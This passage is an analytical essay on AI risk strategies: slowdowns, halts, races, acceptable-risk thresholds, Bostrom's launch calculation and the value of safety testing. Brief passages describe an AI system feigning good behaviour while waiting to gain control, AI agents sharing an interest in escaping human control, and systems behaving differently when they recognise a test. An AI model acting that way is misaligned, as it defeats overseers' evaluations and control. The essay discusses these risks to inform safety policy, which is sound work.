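Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful about a world that doesn't halt AI development. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he gives roughly 50-50 odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. But when asked to rate how well humanity is handling AI on a scale from 0 to 10, he said it was probably close to 0.

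He calls his hopeful scenario "success without dignity". In its first phase, AI systems are about as capable as people, and some are misaligned, but they aren't all seeking power. Relatively simple precautions are enough to get useful work out of them. In the second phase, people use that work to prepare for superintelligence. Because developers can run so many copies, even a few months could yield millions of person-years of research into alignment and security. Success might also require only some companies to behave responsibly, if their AI systems could detect and counter the rogue ones.

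The weak point is the evidence from the first phase. Karnofsky himself thinks that the best strategy for an AI system bent on taking over might be to do nothing wrong and wait for people to give it more and more control. If so, useful systems would look the same as systems waiting to take over. MIRI raises a further problem. The first systems as capable as people may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. MIRI accepts that the approach might work if developers took much more care than they do now, but calls it a gamble.

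Even odds of things going well are far from near-certain success, and Karnofsky doesn't think better work inside companies would be enough to get there. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to reach a really low risk without government policy, because high assurance would require an end to the race and the same rules for everyone. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in one of the companies he defends. That is a reason to examine his case for working there carefully, although such a gloomy forecast does little to promote the company.

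One plan between a halt and a race is to slow development under international supervision. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the extra decade is meant to give people time to solve alignment, share the benefits and prevent power from becoming concentrated in a few hands.

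In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already given odds of 25 to 30 per cent for a similar outcome, in which humanity reaches a future with international coordination, verified agreements, and democratic decisions about the values of superintelligent systems. His estimate is mainly a forecast of what people will do rather than a measure of a plan's quality, so it isn't directly comparable with Karnofsky's even odds.

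A plan helps only if people carry it out. If Plan A were certain to succeed once governments adopted it, but they had only a 30 per cent chance of adopting it and the chance of a good outcome were otherwise 50 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. A government deciding whether to support the plan should consider how much its support would raise that figure. The plan's low chance of being adopted is not a reason to withhold support.

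### A claim of 99.99 per cent

Craig Kaplan, an entrepreneur who owns the website superintelligence.com, is one of very few people who claim to know a near-certain route to success. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he described a three-phase plan. He put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more with current AI and its guardrails. He said it would fall to 1 per cent or less once millions of people had a "personalised superintelligence", and to 0.01 per cent or less once these systems formed networks.

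In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) proposes building superintelligence out of many AI agents that people train and customise, and argues that this design also deals with transparency and alignment. His main argument is that AI systems in a network could check one another's work faster than people can think. He also expects a more intelligent system to be more thoughtful and to see that killing everybody is a poor purpose.

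To cut the risk from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the network would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Three independent checks that each missed one catastrophe in ten would achieve this, but AI agents that share training methods and data will tend to make the same mistakes. They might also share an interest in escaping human control. Karnofsky thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even if each had a different reason. Shapira doubted that peaceful systems could survive alongside one that wanted to conquer everything.

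Kaplan's numbers don't come from tests of such a network. He told Shapira that no one knows the probability of doom, and that his own survey data, from people who chose to visit his website, are bad. The 0.01 per cent is best read as a design target. It is a sensible one, and checks between AI systems may well reduce the risk, but neither point is evidence that the design would meet it.

### How a halt and a race go wrong

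A secret project could defeat a halt or a slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors need to track only a very large majority of chips, because any hidden data centre would then be small compared with the rest. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips as well as on their share. The disagreement probably reflects a difference between the plans. Supervised projects keep advancing under Plan A and could stay ahead of a small hidden one, whereas a halt stops them and gives the hidden project as long as it needs. A defender of Plan A argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a secret project would also struggle to use the best human experts, who would be breaking the law by working on it.

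In an open race, by contrast, nobody has to hide. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many developers, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everybody. If 20 groups each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 64 per cent.

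Some advocates of racing want the United States to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for this in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on China not starting a war to prevent an American victory, and on Washington caring enough about safety to give up some of its lead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. The United States might also not have a real lead. Kokotajlo says that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated their systems and could take what it really wanted. If China stole the leading model, the American developer would have no extra time to work on safety.

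The race could lead to war even if nobody lost control of an AI system. A state that feared permanent defeat might attack its rival's data centres, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country risking war over a technology that looks harmless, but think it more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very fast. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

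Enforcing a halt would give governments powers they could abuse, such as controlling large computing sites, monitoring what people train there and keeping track of researchers. Researchers at MIRI propose limiting these powers and making their use transparent. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its builders could control it. If it turned out to be a century away, people would have accepted the surveillance and gained very little.

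A halt could also last too long. Under the draft, the conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the technology. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition is reasonable, but a government that preferred the ban could always point to one that nobody had met. If the ban stayed in place indefinitely, humanity would lose any gains in medicine and prosperity that superintelligence might have brought. The plan would still be a success as measured by the catastrophe probability, which covers only extinction and loss of control. A later generation could still lift the ban, so this failure would be less final than extinction.

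### Whether self-interest could sustain a halt

Critics of a moratorium often say that it goes against each state's interests, because whoever stops will lose to whoever doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests this claim with a mathematical game in which two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe inflicts a loss of C on each state, where C can be larger than 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. A state that paused never causes a catastrophe, but it is less likely to win against a state that races.

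Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything, so that W is 1. Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with the sharper of their two settings for how far a small advantage decides the race, give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They race, even though both may wish they hadn't.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race.
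- If C is above about 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

If both governments thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good (C = 5), either a moratorium or a race could sustain itself, depending on whether they trusted each other. Inspectors who could show each side that the other had stopped would make it safe to keep pausing. They would make much less difference if C were 1, because each state would then want to cheat.

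The thresholds depend heavily on the circumstances. If the outcome of the race is more uncertain, cutting corners brings less of an advantage, and the upper threshold falls from 8.9 to about 2.2. If instead W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps something, it falls to about 5.9. In an unequal contest, the weaker state may race even if the stronger one pauses. Suppose C is 2 and the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides paused. The leader does best to pause, but the laggard does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to about 38 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then nearly 6 per cent.

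The game is a counterexample to the claim that a moratorium is always against a state's interests, but it provides much less evidence about whether one would succeed. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, which an advocate of near-certain success would need to prove. States that pause in the game can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a halt lasting decades. The game also has only two players, who choose once, and the authors expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

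Roussel and colleagues also treat C as a fact that both states know, though governments will act on what they believe it to be. As evidence that the perceived danger is rising, they cite expert warnings, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. But many decision-makers may not share this view. Karnofsky rejects the idea that AI developers are trapped in a race they would all like to leave, because he thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If he is right, C is low for the people who matter, and inspections won't help until they change their minds. Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium is limited at present.

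### Near-certainty for a strategy

A figure such as 99.9 per cent for a whole strategy's chance of success can only be a degree of belief. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing thousands of valves, but humanity will go through the arrival of superintelligence at most once, and governments, companies and perhaps AI systems will react to any plan for it. Much of that belief will therefore be about politics, and no one has a record of forecasting treaties that would justify so much confidence in one lasting for decades.

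Parts of a strategy could come closer to an engineer's standard. States could test the claim "If inspectors look for hidden chips, they will find nearly all of them" by hiding some and sending teams to search. MIRI's statement that its treaty would be technically sufficient today is also conditional, since it concerns what would happen if states adopted and enforced the treaty. Even very strong evidence for such a claim would not show whether states will do so.

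A strategy could also aim for near-certainty about particular decisions, by requiring very strong evidence that an irreversible step is safe before anyone takes it. This wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because the evidence might never come and someone might ignore the rule. A company can apply the rule to its own models, and a government can apply it to the companies within its borders. Applying it everywhere would require an agreement that covers all other companies and governments, with the 95 per cent steps that involves.

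## How much risk the benefits could justify

Anyone who demands strong evidence before taking an irreversible step must still decide how much risk to accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants allow very little. Bostrom, by contrast, calculates that launching a superintelligence could lengthen the average person's expected life even if it were 90 per cent likely to kill everyone. The regulators and Bostrom both weigh risks against benefits, but they make different assumptions about how large the benefits are, what else people could do, and whose lives count.

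### Limits in other industries

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a particular harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list several that regulators use:

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | – | flight-hour |
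| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | year |

Where regulators set two limits, they typically tolerate a risk between them only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means paying for safety improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, though they cover different activities, so AI regulators have no single industrial standard to copy.

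These limits are annual rates, whereas people usually give the risk from AI as a total. At the level of risk British regulators call broadly acceptable, someone who lived beside a nuclear plant for 50 years would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying because of it. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a risk to each person of about 1 per cent a year. That is 100 times the level the regulators consider unacceptable from a nuclear plant, and 10,000 times the level they consider broadly acceptable.

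The gap is far wider if the limit also depends on how many people would die at once. A 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people amounts to 0.001 expected deaths a year. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the same number of expected deaths means a yearly chance of about 1 in 8 trillion. No regulator designed these limits for extinction risks, and nobody could verify that a risk was that low.

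Stuart Russell wants AI developers to meet a comparable standard by showing that the risk of losing control is as low as the risks people accept from nuclear power. Max Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one, much as physicists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A company could publish a figure of 10 per cent and carry on, so a calculation alone doesn't settle what to do. But a limit on risk is of little use without a credible estimate to compare it with, and no existing test or safety case could support an estimate as low as the figures in the table.

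Regulators also chose their limits with particular benefits in mind. Koessler and colleagues found that some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and that most seem to have copied other industries or countries. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, which could supply the same electricity, so a strict limit on nuclear power didn't put the electricity supply at risk. If ageing could be cured only with superintelligence, people might lose far more under a strict limit on AI.

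Few regulators have tried to weigh costs and benefits systematically, but maritime regulators have. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airlines' revenues as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues observe that this method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the discoverer's revenue.

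### Whether AI companies should state a limit

AI companies accept some risk whenever they release a powerful model, whether or not they quantify it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Those that had published thresholds by then mostly defined them by capability, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that a capability threshold doesn't show how much harm the company expects, because the expected harm also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

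Some argue that a company should decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate for a new model, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the estimate is. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare the danger of cyberattacks with that of biological weapons and spend its safety budget accordingly.

Koessler and colleagues worry most that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, as one consideration among several. They would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit.

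A company's added risk depends on what would happen without it. Suppose five companies are about to release equally dangerous models. Each can claim that its release adds almost no risk, because the other four would cause the disaster anyway. All five could then meet a strict limit on added risk while the total risk stayed just as high. A limit on the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies.

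Stating a limit on acceptable risk would be useful even while estimates of the risk are poor. A company whose leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still go ahead would have to say openly that it finds that risk acceptable, and explain what benefits could justify it.

### Bostrom's calculation

Russell and others have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

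A general formula covers his simplest model, the choice between launching now and never launching. If a person's chance of dying stays at a constant yearly rate m, their remaining life expectancy is 1/m years. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case, and x the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching gives q₁/m₁ with probability 1 − x, and nothing otherwise. Launching is therefore better if

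(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, or equivalently x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Bostrom gets his 40 years without superintelligence by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. If the quality of life stays the same, the formula gives his limit of 97 per cent with these figures.

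If people gained only 20 years of life, they could accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. That limit would rise to 67 per cent if their 60 remaining years were also twice as good as life today. If they lived twice as well but no longer than they do now, the limit would be 50 per cent.

The averages don't show how much people differ. Suppose again that success adds 20 years. An 80-year-old with 8 years left could accept a risk of up to 71 per cent, but a child with 70 years left could accept only 22 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. No single limit would suit both groups, even if they agreed on the facts.

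The limit is a break-even point, so reducing the risk is still worthwhile once x is below it. With 1,400 years at stake, lowering x by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy, about a third of what they have left. Anyone who accepts the calculation therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research at almost any level of risk.

### What the 97 per cent depends on

This figure depends on success bringing 1,400 years of life. Suppose a superintelligence that spares humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of providing this, and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. People would then have an average of 176 years after a successful launch, and the limit falls to 77 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the limit is 25 per cent. Moderate doubts about the medicine, or about whether its owners would share it, therefore make little difference, but someone who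 thinks long life very unlikely should accept much less risk.

The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A tyrant with a superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the limit would be just under 49 per cent.

Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent is on the chance of extinction, and he notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. The tolerable chance of building such a system could therefore be higher, plausibly as high as 100 per cent on his assumptions. His limit doesn't apply to p(doom) when that includes a permanent loss of control, as it often does. A person who would hate to live under the rule of machines, however long and comfortably, needs a lower limit.

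The formula also gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the coming year. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would be the same if they refused. In his later models, additional years lose value at a rate he takes from health economics. For a simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, that adjustment lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent.

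Discounting the future has a larger effect. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year (Bostrom's middle setting), a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 about 33, so the limit drops to 44 per cent. People may have no good reason to care less about a year merely because it is later, but anyone who does should value the prospect of 1,400 years much less.

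Some people think that about 70 years make a full life and that more would add little. On this view, a healthy 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 would be risking 40 years for almost no gain. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but it can't show how much anyone would value their 900th year.

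Finally, people who don't launch a superintelligence now could still live longer through ordinary medicine, or launch one later. If medicine doubled their remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the limit would still be 94 per cent. If it gave them 700 years, the limit would be 50 per cent, and if it could extend their lives as much as a superintelligence could, they would have no reason to risk death for a longer life. A 50 per cent risk is well below Bostrom's limit, but accepting it now would be foolish if a few more years of research could cut it to 5 per cent. He analyses when to launch in separate models.

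### Wealth as the benefit

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer through economic growth. His answer depends above all on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In Jones's simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, a typical American figure, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as a 6 per cent cut in consumption. Growth of 10 per cent is worth more than that, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, money matters less to them and a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop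 using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, it is as bad as a 12 per cent cut in consumption from the start, so they should never use the AI.

Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If running the AI carries a 1 per cent yearly risk that everyone dies, people with this level of risk aversion should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of about one in three. At a value of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk.

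The answers differ so much because, at a value of 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, even infinite wealth would raise well-being only to 7, so there is little point in risking the 6 to gain 1 more.

Jones also built a model in which people face the whole risk at once, as in Bostrom's. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The highest risk of extinction they should accept is:

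| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption immediately | Growth of 10% a year, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the two higher values, doubling people's lifespan justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. A longer life gives them more years to enjoy, and extinction would also take away years, so the gain doesn't diminish the way the gain from extra wealth does. Bostrom's very high limit likewise comes mostly from longevity. Someone who expects AI to bring prosperity but no great advance in medicine should accept a risk of a few per cent at most, unless they value wealth as in the first row.

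Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get even more extreme answers. With relative risk aversion of 1, the highest acceptable risk ranges from about 6 to 91 per cent, depending on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how much people discount the future. With relative risk aversion of 2, it is between 1 and 14 in a million, a level many industrial regulators would accept.

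The second result calls for some caution because it depends on how close well-being already is to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. With relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with the six that Jones uses. People who valued life that highly would hardly ever risk crossing a road to save money, so Jones's 5 per cent is a better guide to what this degree of risk aversion implies.

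People also differ in their attitude to risk. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. He also expects people in poor countries to accept more risk than people in rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to them. He cautions against treating his results as predictions or recommendations.

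### Killing 97 per cent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Critics have focused on this reading. Suppose a government could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. Under the formula, the plan would be worthwhile, because the average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet if the government chose the survivors by lottery, each person would face the same odds as in an AI launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody.

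The critics then argue that the launch is even worse than the massacre. After the massacre, 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. On their view, anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the massacre to the launch, and since the massacre is plainly unacceptable, so is the launch.

Bostrom replies that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions. He never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and it leaves out much that matters, including how the benefits are distributed. He adds that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the results are equally good or bad. A lottery would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal lives, and some people regard such inequality as bad in itself.

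These are fair reasons to think the massacre worse than the formula implies, but they are weaker as a defence of the launch. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress might excuse a government that merely failed to stop a company, but the company would find it harder to use that excuse because the company itself would be deciding to launch. The objection also applies at lower risks. A 20 per cent chance of extinction is well within Bostrom's limit, yet few people would agree to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer.

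Jones acknowledges the same feature in his own work. His models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He writes that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

### Consent and what people actually want

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. He sees a "shockingly elitist mindset" in this omission. Häggström thinks that requiring informed consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which he considers somewhat excessive. But he would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence.

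Consent helps explain why people accept much greater risks from surgery than from nuclear plants. A patient chooses the risk and receives the benefit, while a plant's neighbours may not have chosen the risk and receive only the same electricity as everyone else. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected among the established grounds for accepting a risk. Superintelligence might benefit everyone it puts at risk, as surgery does, but a few people would choose that risk for everyone else.

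A vote would not fully solve the problem of consent. If 60 per cent of people voted to launch, the other 40 per cent would face a risk of death they hadn't agreed to. A 60 per cent vote against would deny people with terminal illnesses what might be their only chance of a cure, also without their agreement. Voters would also need to know what risk they were accepting, but experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. These problems still don't justify letting a handful of executives decide. Häggström's demand is much easier to defend as a minimum condition for a launch than as sufficient grounds for one.

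Häggström's other complaint is about what people want. He suspects that if an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would refuse incredulously, and certainly wouldn't answer 95 or 20 per cent. He calls it paternalism to insist that such people are confused and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. He cites no survey to support his guess, and Bostrom's formula doesn't rest on one either, though it would be fairly easy to ask people.

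Bostrom takes into account that people care about one another. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. But many people also want humanity to continue, and no opposing wish offsets that one. The same is true of a wish to live in a world one can understand. His calculation leaves these wishes out, even though people alive today have them, because it counts only how long people live and how good their lives are for them.

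### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who might come to exist. The difference matters a great deal here because extinction would prevent every later generation from being born.

Suppose someone in 1900 had offered humanity the same bargain: a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life for everyone then alive. By Bostrom's formula, humanity should have accepted. We would then very probably never have existed, but on a strictly person-affecting view that would have been no reason to refuse.

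A small change to the formula shows how much the answer depends on this. Let K be the value of humanity's continued existence, measured in years of life for each person alive today. Suppose for now that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + K) > 40 + K, or equivalently x < 1,360/(1,400 + K).

If K is 0, the limit is Bostrom's 97 per cent. If K is 1,400, meaning that people value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives, the limit is 49 per cent. It falls to 12 per cent if K is 10,000, and to about 1.3 per cent if K is 100,000. K could represent how much existing people care about the future, so it doesn't require an impersonal view. But someone who counts every future life equally would set K very high, and could arrive at a limit close to those of the nuclear industry.

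However, humanity might not survive without superintelligence. Bostrom argues that a safe one could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and war. If y is the chance of extinction without superintelligence, and K is so large that individual lifespans hardly matter, launching is better when x is less than y. A person who thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself by other means could accept up to a 10 per cent risk from AI. The limit would be higher if a future with superintelligence would be much better than one without it. The impersonal view therefore supports "never" less firmly than it might seem to.

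Jones also found, surprisingly, that the effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, more weight lowers the acceptable risk, in the limit to zero. But if AI also lengthens life, later generations benefit too. Suppose the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The population would eventually double, and someone who simply adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives could accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that gain. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt this way of counting well-being.

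Bostrom has said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and isn't sure any single view is. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside others, and that the implications of each are worth working out separately. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than all possible future people, since they spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change. His critics reply that caring less about future generations is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

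Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds this too convenient. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will take its conclusions literally. Working out what one moral view implies is legitimate, but a reader can't accept the paper's 97 per cent figure without also accepting that view.

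The two views differ most about delay. On the person-affecting view, every year of waiting is a serious loss, because tens of millions of people die who might have lived for centuries. On an impersonal view, the loss is much smaller. If humanity's future would last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose about 1 part in 100,000 of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right on this view if they made extinction less likely.

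## When it pays to wait for more evidence

Delay loses many lives on the person-affecting view and comparatively little on the impersonal one, but on either view people may also learn more by waiting. A government that postpones an irreversible step can still take it later, once people know more about whether it is safe. The value of keeping that option depends on what evidence will arrive and how people will use it.

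### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem for land that people can either preserve or develop in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a forest is worth 10 as timber. Left standing, it is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, depending on what lives there. That averages 8, so felling it looks better. But if biologists will find out which within a year, the owner can wait, keep the forest if it is worth 16, and fell it otherwise. Waiting then yields 13 on average, so it is better than felling now if the delay costs less than 3.

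Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In this example it is 3. It exists only because felling is irreversible. If the owner could restore the forest overnight, there would be no reason to wait for the biologists. Arrow and Fisher showed that even an owner who doesn't mind risk should subtract the lost option value from the benefits of development. Their result doesn't rule out irreversible choices, since a large enough benefit can outweigh that loss.

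An AI launch that kills everyone is irreversible, but waiting also has irreversible effects, because people die during the delay.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer has built a system that has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A successful launch is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. Launching now is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, while never launching is worth 0.

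The developer could also run a test first. It passes every safe system, but the delay costs 10. If it catches every dangerous system, the developer launches only safe ones, and testing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70. If it catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems, there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which lowers the value to 50. For a test that catches a share c of dangerous systems, the value is

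0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × (1 − c) × 1,000 − 10 = 200c − 130.

This is negative if c is below 0.65, so never launching is better if the test catches fewer than 65 per cent of dangerous systems.

Some tests are too weak to affect the decision. With these stakes, the developer should launch only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A pass on a test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous systems lowers the chance from 20 per cent to exactly that level. With a weaker test, the developer should refuse to launch even after a pass, so it would lose 10 by testing without changing its decision.

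Launching a dangerous system despite its test result does as much damage as failing to detect the danger. If the test catches every dangerous system but the developer launches 35 per cent of the systems that fail it, testing is again worth no more than never launching. False alarms matter less here, since blocking one safe system in ten reduces the value of testing by 8, while missing one dangerous system in ten reduces it by 20.

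A test is also worth less when the answer is hardly in doubt. Even a perfect test is worth the delay only if the chance of danger is between 1 and 90 per cent. Below 1 per cent the developer should launch at once, and above 90 per cent the system is too unlikely to pass to justify the delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if trustworthy evidence will arrive and change the decision.

How good the test must be depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who cares about all future generations might value a catastrophe at −1,000,000. The test would then have to catch at least 99.965 per cent of dangerous systems, which is far more than anyone could demonstrate for a system that may behave differently when it recognises a test.

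### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

A regulator can also let people use a technology in some industries before others. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity faster than the old one, but people may misuse it, and society learns about that risk only over time. The best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, people should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves, because improvement also increases the harm it could do. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly, and one rule for all industries usually isn't enough to correct this.

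People in that model learn as time passes, but much of what is known about AI comes from building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. Learning by doing means scaling a technology up to see what happens, at the risk of spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw. Learning by waiting means holding the scale fixed while evidence accumulates, which delays the benefits. More of one can't always replace the other. For example, a side effect that takes a year to appear won't show up in the first month, however many people use the product.

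A regulator may have to control a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator, but bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes.

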